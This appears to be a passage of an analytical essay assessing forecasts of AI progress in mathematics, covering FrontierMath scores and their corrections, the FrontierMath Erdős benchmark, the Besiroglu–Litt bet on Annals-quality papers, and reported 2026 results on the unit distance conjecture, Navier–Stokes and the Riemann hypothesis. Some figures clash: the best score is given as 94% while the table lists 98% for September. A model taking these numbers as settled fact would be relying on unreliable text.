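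Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* had projected that a single model would reach 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026, and that the benchmark could be solved as early as 2027. Both projections came from an S-shaped curve fitted to the best score at each date, without accounting for computing power or any other factor. Burnham thought his own result made the 70% more believable, because new models could get most of the way there just by reliably solving the problems that some model had already solved once.

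The two 70% figures are easy to confuse. Burnham's was a limit on a fixed group of models, and training a new model changes the odds on every problem. In his simplified example, a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. That model would solve the problem about once in 1,000 tries, so Burnham's check of 100 extra runs would probably not have produced a solution. A new model that gets each step right 90% of the time would solve the same problem on 35% of tries. A problem can therefore go from apparently impossible to fairly routine just because the new model is more reliable at steps the old one could already do.

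OpenAI reported scores of at least 25% for its o3 and o3-mini models, but Epoch measured only 11% for o3-mini. In a comment under *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used far more computation, extra tools or a vote among many answers. The later scores in the table come mainly from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The GPT-5.4 Pro figures combine the separate scores given earlier for problems that OpenAI could and could not see.

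| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six | Under 2% | – | Original |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 11% | – | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | – | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Original |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Original |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Original |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83% | Corrected |
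| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% | Corrected |

Forecasts did well over a few months but badly over longer periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in a survey about 2025, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened. In March 2025 he had thought that the score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, but the best score was 94% by September.

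Part of that rise came from repairs to the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. The new version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones out of 350, or 42% in total. When the benchmark launched, Epoch had estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correcting.

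If a third of the original problems had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%, so the 70% that Epoch projected for that test was probably unattainable. Burnham's estimate that 20% of the problems were too hard no longer holds either, because his 70% ceiling and the faulty third already add up to more than 100%. Some of the problems that looked too hard for AI in October 2025 probably had no correct answer that the grader would accept.

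The 70% projection was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the original problems fell well short, but Epoch replaced those problems less than three weeks before the deadline. On the corrected set, AI had passed 70% by September at the latest. I don't think a delay of at most a few months is a serious failure of the method, but the curve's date of 2027 for solving the whole benchmark was too late.

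Burnham had also proposed a way to interpret a high score. If the gains were on the 57% of problems that some model had already solved, AI had become more reliable, and if they were on the rest, it had gained new abilities. But so many problems were rewritten that a newly solved problem may have been unsolvable in its original form. The rise from 57% to 94% is therefore weaker evidence of substantial new abilities than it would ordinarily be.

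The larger misjudgement was about what would follow from solving the benchmark. *AI in 2030* quoted mathematicians who expected an AI this good to check calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work, while people supplied the direction and insight. Epoch thought it plausible, but unclear, that AI would prove substantial results by itself before 2030. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in May 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the benchmark. Progress on questions with known answers did foreshadow progress on open ones, but Epoch couldn't tell from the benchmark curve how far apart the two would be, and its guess was too cautious.

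### FrontierMath Erdős

The 68 problems that Adamczewski and Bloom gave to five AI systems had no known answers. All are conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose them from the 652 problems then open in his online catalogue, taking only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, within the $300 budget and a limit of 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

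GPT-6 Astra's launch score of 3% represents two conjectures: one about colouring infinite graphs, which it refuted for $218, and one about the prime factors of sums, which it proved for $247. It also refuted a third, from 1931, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The first *n* powers of two have this property, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

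That result does not count towards the score because Epoch underestimated its cost. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. At Astra's actual prices, the refutation cost $405. Including it would raise the score to 4%.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes less systematic attempts with bigger budgets. These brought Astra's total to five conjectures, at a cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Luck mattered for only some problems. Astra refuted the graph-colouring conjecture in all six attempts, once for only $47, but resolved two of the additional conjectures in just one attempt out of three. Another 172 attempts on 56 conjectures all failed.

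By 29 October, when the list on Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page was last updated, 17 of the conjectures, or 25%, had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. This figure and the official score of 3% measure different things. The official score estimates how often one model succeeds on a single attempt with a fixed budget and no human help. The list can only grow, and it includes solutions from any person or system, at any cost and after any number of failures, so it is the better guide to how many of these problems are still open.

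The official score also understates mathematical ability, because a model may find an argument but use up its budget while writing it in Lean. The refutation of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalise a deep result that the standard library lacked. The conjectures on the list are also not fully independent. Seven concern the same kind of number set, and three are versions of one question about colouring the plane, so a single insight could solve several at once.

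At the launch, Epoch described AI breakthroughs on problems of this standard as "real but still fairly uncommon". That was fair, since Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems as significant as these. Eight weeks later, AI had solved a quarter of the set. As with Burnham's ceiling, a careful measurement of existing systems at a fixed budget poorly predicted what a company could do on the same problems with a different system and more computation.

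### Burnham on what benchmarks can still measure

Burnham's *RIP classic reasoning benchmarks. What's next?*, which Epoch AI published in May 2026, argues that the old kind of test is no longer useful. Its designers could assume that the questions were pure text, took little time and were easy to grade, and that human experts would do better than AI. Burnham thinks that designers now have to give up at least one of these assumptions. He doesn't conclude that benchmarks are finished, and he argued against that pessimism in a podcast the same month.

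FrontierMath Erdős gives up the advantage of human experts over AI, since no expert had solved any of its problems. A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the remaining problems anyone could solve. Every published solution may also end up in the training data of later models. First Proof gives up easy grading. Its second round needed 30 referees to judge 39 submissions, and the organisers would have to repeat that work for each new system.

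Easy grading is probably the condition that matters most for forecasts about mathematicians, because no program can grade the choice of a question. Every benchmark in the FrontierMath series gives the AI its question. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark tests whether AI can solve problems, not whether it can find them. They cite Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right statement for a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

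## Dated predictions and bets, and how they turned out

Besiroglu bet against rapid AI progress in 2022 and in favour of it three years later. The 2022 bet answered an online post that saw a more than 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this was greatly overstated (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. Two of the seven concerned mathematics:

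- An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, without a calculator or the ability to run code.
- An AI wins a gold medal at the IMO, on problems that were not in its training data.

The other five included a billion-dollar training run and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a version for 2030 in which they would risk $1 to win $3. Offering those odds required little confidence in such slow progress, because their side was worth taking even at a 30% chance of it.

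Two readers accepted the bet. By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded that December. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett admitted that his timelines "were simply too long". He said he had chosen the events carelessly, since existing trends already suggested he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. He estimated, for example, that about 80% of the MATH problems needed only a standard method. AI reached the IMO's gold-medal standard in mid-2025, well after both men had paid but within the deadline. Barnett still defended only the dishwashing robot condition, which fits Erdil's view that physical work will be automated late.

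### The bet on Annals-quality papers

In March 2025 Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, mocked the idea that AI would soon be better than people at everything. In the discussion that followed, he said AI would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu, who was about to leave Epoch, expected it sooner and proposed a bet.

Besiroglu (2025) gave the terms of his bet in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, on the prediction-market site Manifold. He wins if, by March 2030, the best AI models can write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals* published in 2025. The AI must do new research without detailed mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 of computation per paper. Litt is the judge.

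Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, at odds of 3:1. Both would break even on average if Besiroglu had a 25% chance of winning (250/1,000). Their agreement to the bet therefore shows only that Besiroglu thought his chance was at least 25% and Litt thought it was at most 25%. Litt later confirmed that 25% was about his own estimate.

Readers on Manifold asked whether a single paper would be enough for Besiroglu to win. The site's automatic summary attributes the answer to Besiroglu, but he had only posted a reply from ChatGPT. The other comments show that Litt gave the fuller answer. He understood the bet to be about a repeatable ability, because he meant it as a stand-in for whether AI is better at research than top mathematicians. But he thought Besiroglu should also win if an AI autonomously proved the Riemann hypothesis or something comparable before 2030.

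Litt said the $100,000 was a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. In another reply, the writer, probably Litt again, interpreted the limit as the average cost of a successful paper, so if an AI succeeded once in a hundred tries, the cost of the other 99 would count too. Litt was unsure how to settle the bet if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others, and said he would lean towards Besiroglu in unclear cases.

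### Litt's doubts and his concession

In early 2025, Litt was struck that the models had more mathematical knowledge than any person but did little with it. A human with that knowledge would almost certainly have been doing very good research, so he concluded that the models lacked some other ability.

In a conversation with Burnham and a colleague that Epoch AI published in January 2026, Litt described what the models were missing. They were good at inequalities and similar problems, which they could explore by writing code. In algebraic geometry and number theory, they mostly searched the literature for a close match and added a step or two. They also couldn't do any task that takes a person six months, which Litt thought was the main obstacle to automating research, as it was for other kinds of work. When mathematicians meet a new kind of object, they play with examples until they develop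 an intuition for it, but a model could only read the relevant paper until someone trained a new model.

By then Litt considered the bet a poor proxy for AI's superiority. He argued that some mathematicians write *Annals* papers far more often than he does but don't make him redundant, because their strengths differ from his. An AI could likewise produce excellent papers in some areas while people handled the rest. He still put Besiroglu's chances at around 25%, or a little higher.

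Litt also predicted that AI working alone would solve none of the six open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, within ten years. He expected at most one to be solved in that time by anyone. When Burnham asked for a problem that could be solved with enough attention, Litt named M23. He thought mathematicians would solve it if the US government spent a substantial part of its $200 million annual mathematics budget on it. Six people working with AI models solved it that summer in about ten weeks.

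In February 2026 Litt said that he expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him explaining that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. His estimate of his chance of losing had risen from about a quarter to more than a half in roughly a month, before AI had produced any famous result.

Litt conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model. In an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he said that AI had not yet met the terms but that he expected it to very soon. This settled the bet between the two men more than three years early, although nobody has shown that its conditions were met. As the judge, Litt could have waited, so his concession is good evidence of what he believed, though $750 is not much to lose.

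He said he had been wrong because the models acquired some of the missing abilities more easily than he expected and did not need others, since their superhuman strengths made up for the gaps. But he had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he said was definitely not true. In his view, the models' best work still covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

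### Predictions about 2030

In a podcast recorded in the second half of 2025, Sevilla said that in his most likely scenario, AI would have basically solved one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030, doing most of the work while people pointed it in the right direction. He mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as the kind of problem he meant, though perhaps not that specific one. Edelman, who acknowledged not being a mathematician, replied that it would not be that surprising if AI solved it within five years. The transcript that Epoch AI published doesn't label the speakers, but the order of turns makes it fairly clear who is talking.

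Sevilla also imagined asking an AI for a matrix with certain characteristics and getting it in a couple of days, when a mathematician might have needed weeks. The Hadamard matrices announced in August 2026 were much harder to find than the matrix Sevilla imagined.

Neither gave a probability. The most likely of many stories can still be unlikely, and "not that surprising" could mean 10% or 40%, so these predictions can't be scored like Burnham's. They were right about the kind of thing that would happen but expected it to take longer. Both were describing AI trained with about a thousand times as much computation as the models of 2025. Even if computation had grown fivefold a year, which Edelman thought was too fast, it would have grown less than tenfold by November 2026. Mathematics therefore advanced much faster than the growth in computation behind their picture of 2030.

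Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* was more cautious, predicting that discoveries would speed up as AI became a better research assistant. It gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which extra computation had not yet helped much. The report extended trends on tasks where AI was already improving. There was no systematic benchmark for proving new theorems, so this method could not produce a date for autonomous research. Epoch was open about this and presented its predictions as a minimum, but readers who took them as a best guess would have been badly surprised within a year.

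The mathematicians Epoch AI interviewed in late 2024, Fields Medalists Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds and olympiad coach Evan Chen, expected a longer wait. All four agreed that AI could in principle automate most mathematical research. Borcherds guessed that it would overtake humans in "about ten years or so". Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years, because people would first need a lot of experience working with it. But he said full automation might be possible within a decade with investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

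Tao was wrong within about eighteen months if he meant that AI would not produce an important result by itself. If he meant that it would not take over most research, which is what Epoch had asked about, he may still be right. Borcherds's prediction is also unresolved.

### The results of 2026

The unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May, is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a plane. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n* but more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power greater than 1. The model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than this.

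Litt was one of nine mathematicians who checked the argument. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version and traces its crucial ideas to earlier work, much of it in number theory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, Gowers said he would have accepted the result for the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Litt called it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far.

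In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations that describe fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706 results in OpenAI's October release rather than 372, perhaps because some problems produced more than one result.

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. So two Millennium problems had been solved within ten months of Litt's prediction that at most one would be solved in ten years.

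Few people had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that a panel of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said forecasters were still predicting 2035 a week earlier. Edelman's 2025 remark looks good by comparison, though it was casual.

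Binder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Binder also tested the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

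Ordinary research changed more gradually. Abrishami, in a count for Epoch, found that by August only a quarter of new preprints acknowledged using AI. Actual use may well be higher, since the count includes only what authors chose to disclose.

### Would any of these results have won the bet?

Litt's concession means that nobody has to rule on the terms, but applying them shows how close AI has come.

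| Condition | Unit distance (May) | OpenAI's release (October) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | No, though the proof uses ideas from it | Mixed, and only the number theory counts | Yes |
| No detailed guidance | Met | Apparently met | Not met |
| At most $100,000 per paper | Unclear | Probably met for a typical solution, unclear for an *Annals* paper | Unclear |
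| Repeatable | Not shown by one result | Yes for solving open problems, unclear for *Annals* papers | Not shown by one result |

The unit distance result is the strongest candidate for an *Annals*-quality result produced without human help, but discrete geometry is the wrong field. It is also the kind of success Litt wanted to exclude by requiring repeatability. In January he said it wouldn't be enough for an AI to find one strange counterexample to a major conjecture.

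The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not automatically win the bet for Besiroglu, because it involved more human guidance than the bet allowed. Litt had named the hypothesis as the single result that could replace a series of papers, but only if an AI proved it autonomously. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Sevilla had described this kind of collaboration, in which a person chooses the direction.

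The October release is the strongest evidence of repeatability, and the only one of the three that allows a rough estimate of cost. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it attempted, or one in 17. If failures used as much computation as successes, each full solution took about 51 hours of such thinking, including the failed attempts. A budget of $100,000 would cover one full solution at any price up to nearly $2,000 an hour.

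But most of those solutions were not *Annals* papers. At an assumed price of $20 an hour, a full solution costs about $1,000, so the cost is within the limit if at least one in 100 is good enough for the *Annals*. At $200 an hour, at least one in ten would have to be. Failed attempts may also have run longer than successful ones, which would raise the cost. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how many of the number theory results are good enough, which was always for Litt to decide. He would have had to judge the writing as well as the theorems, and OpenAI itself promised better citations and exposition in future releases.
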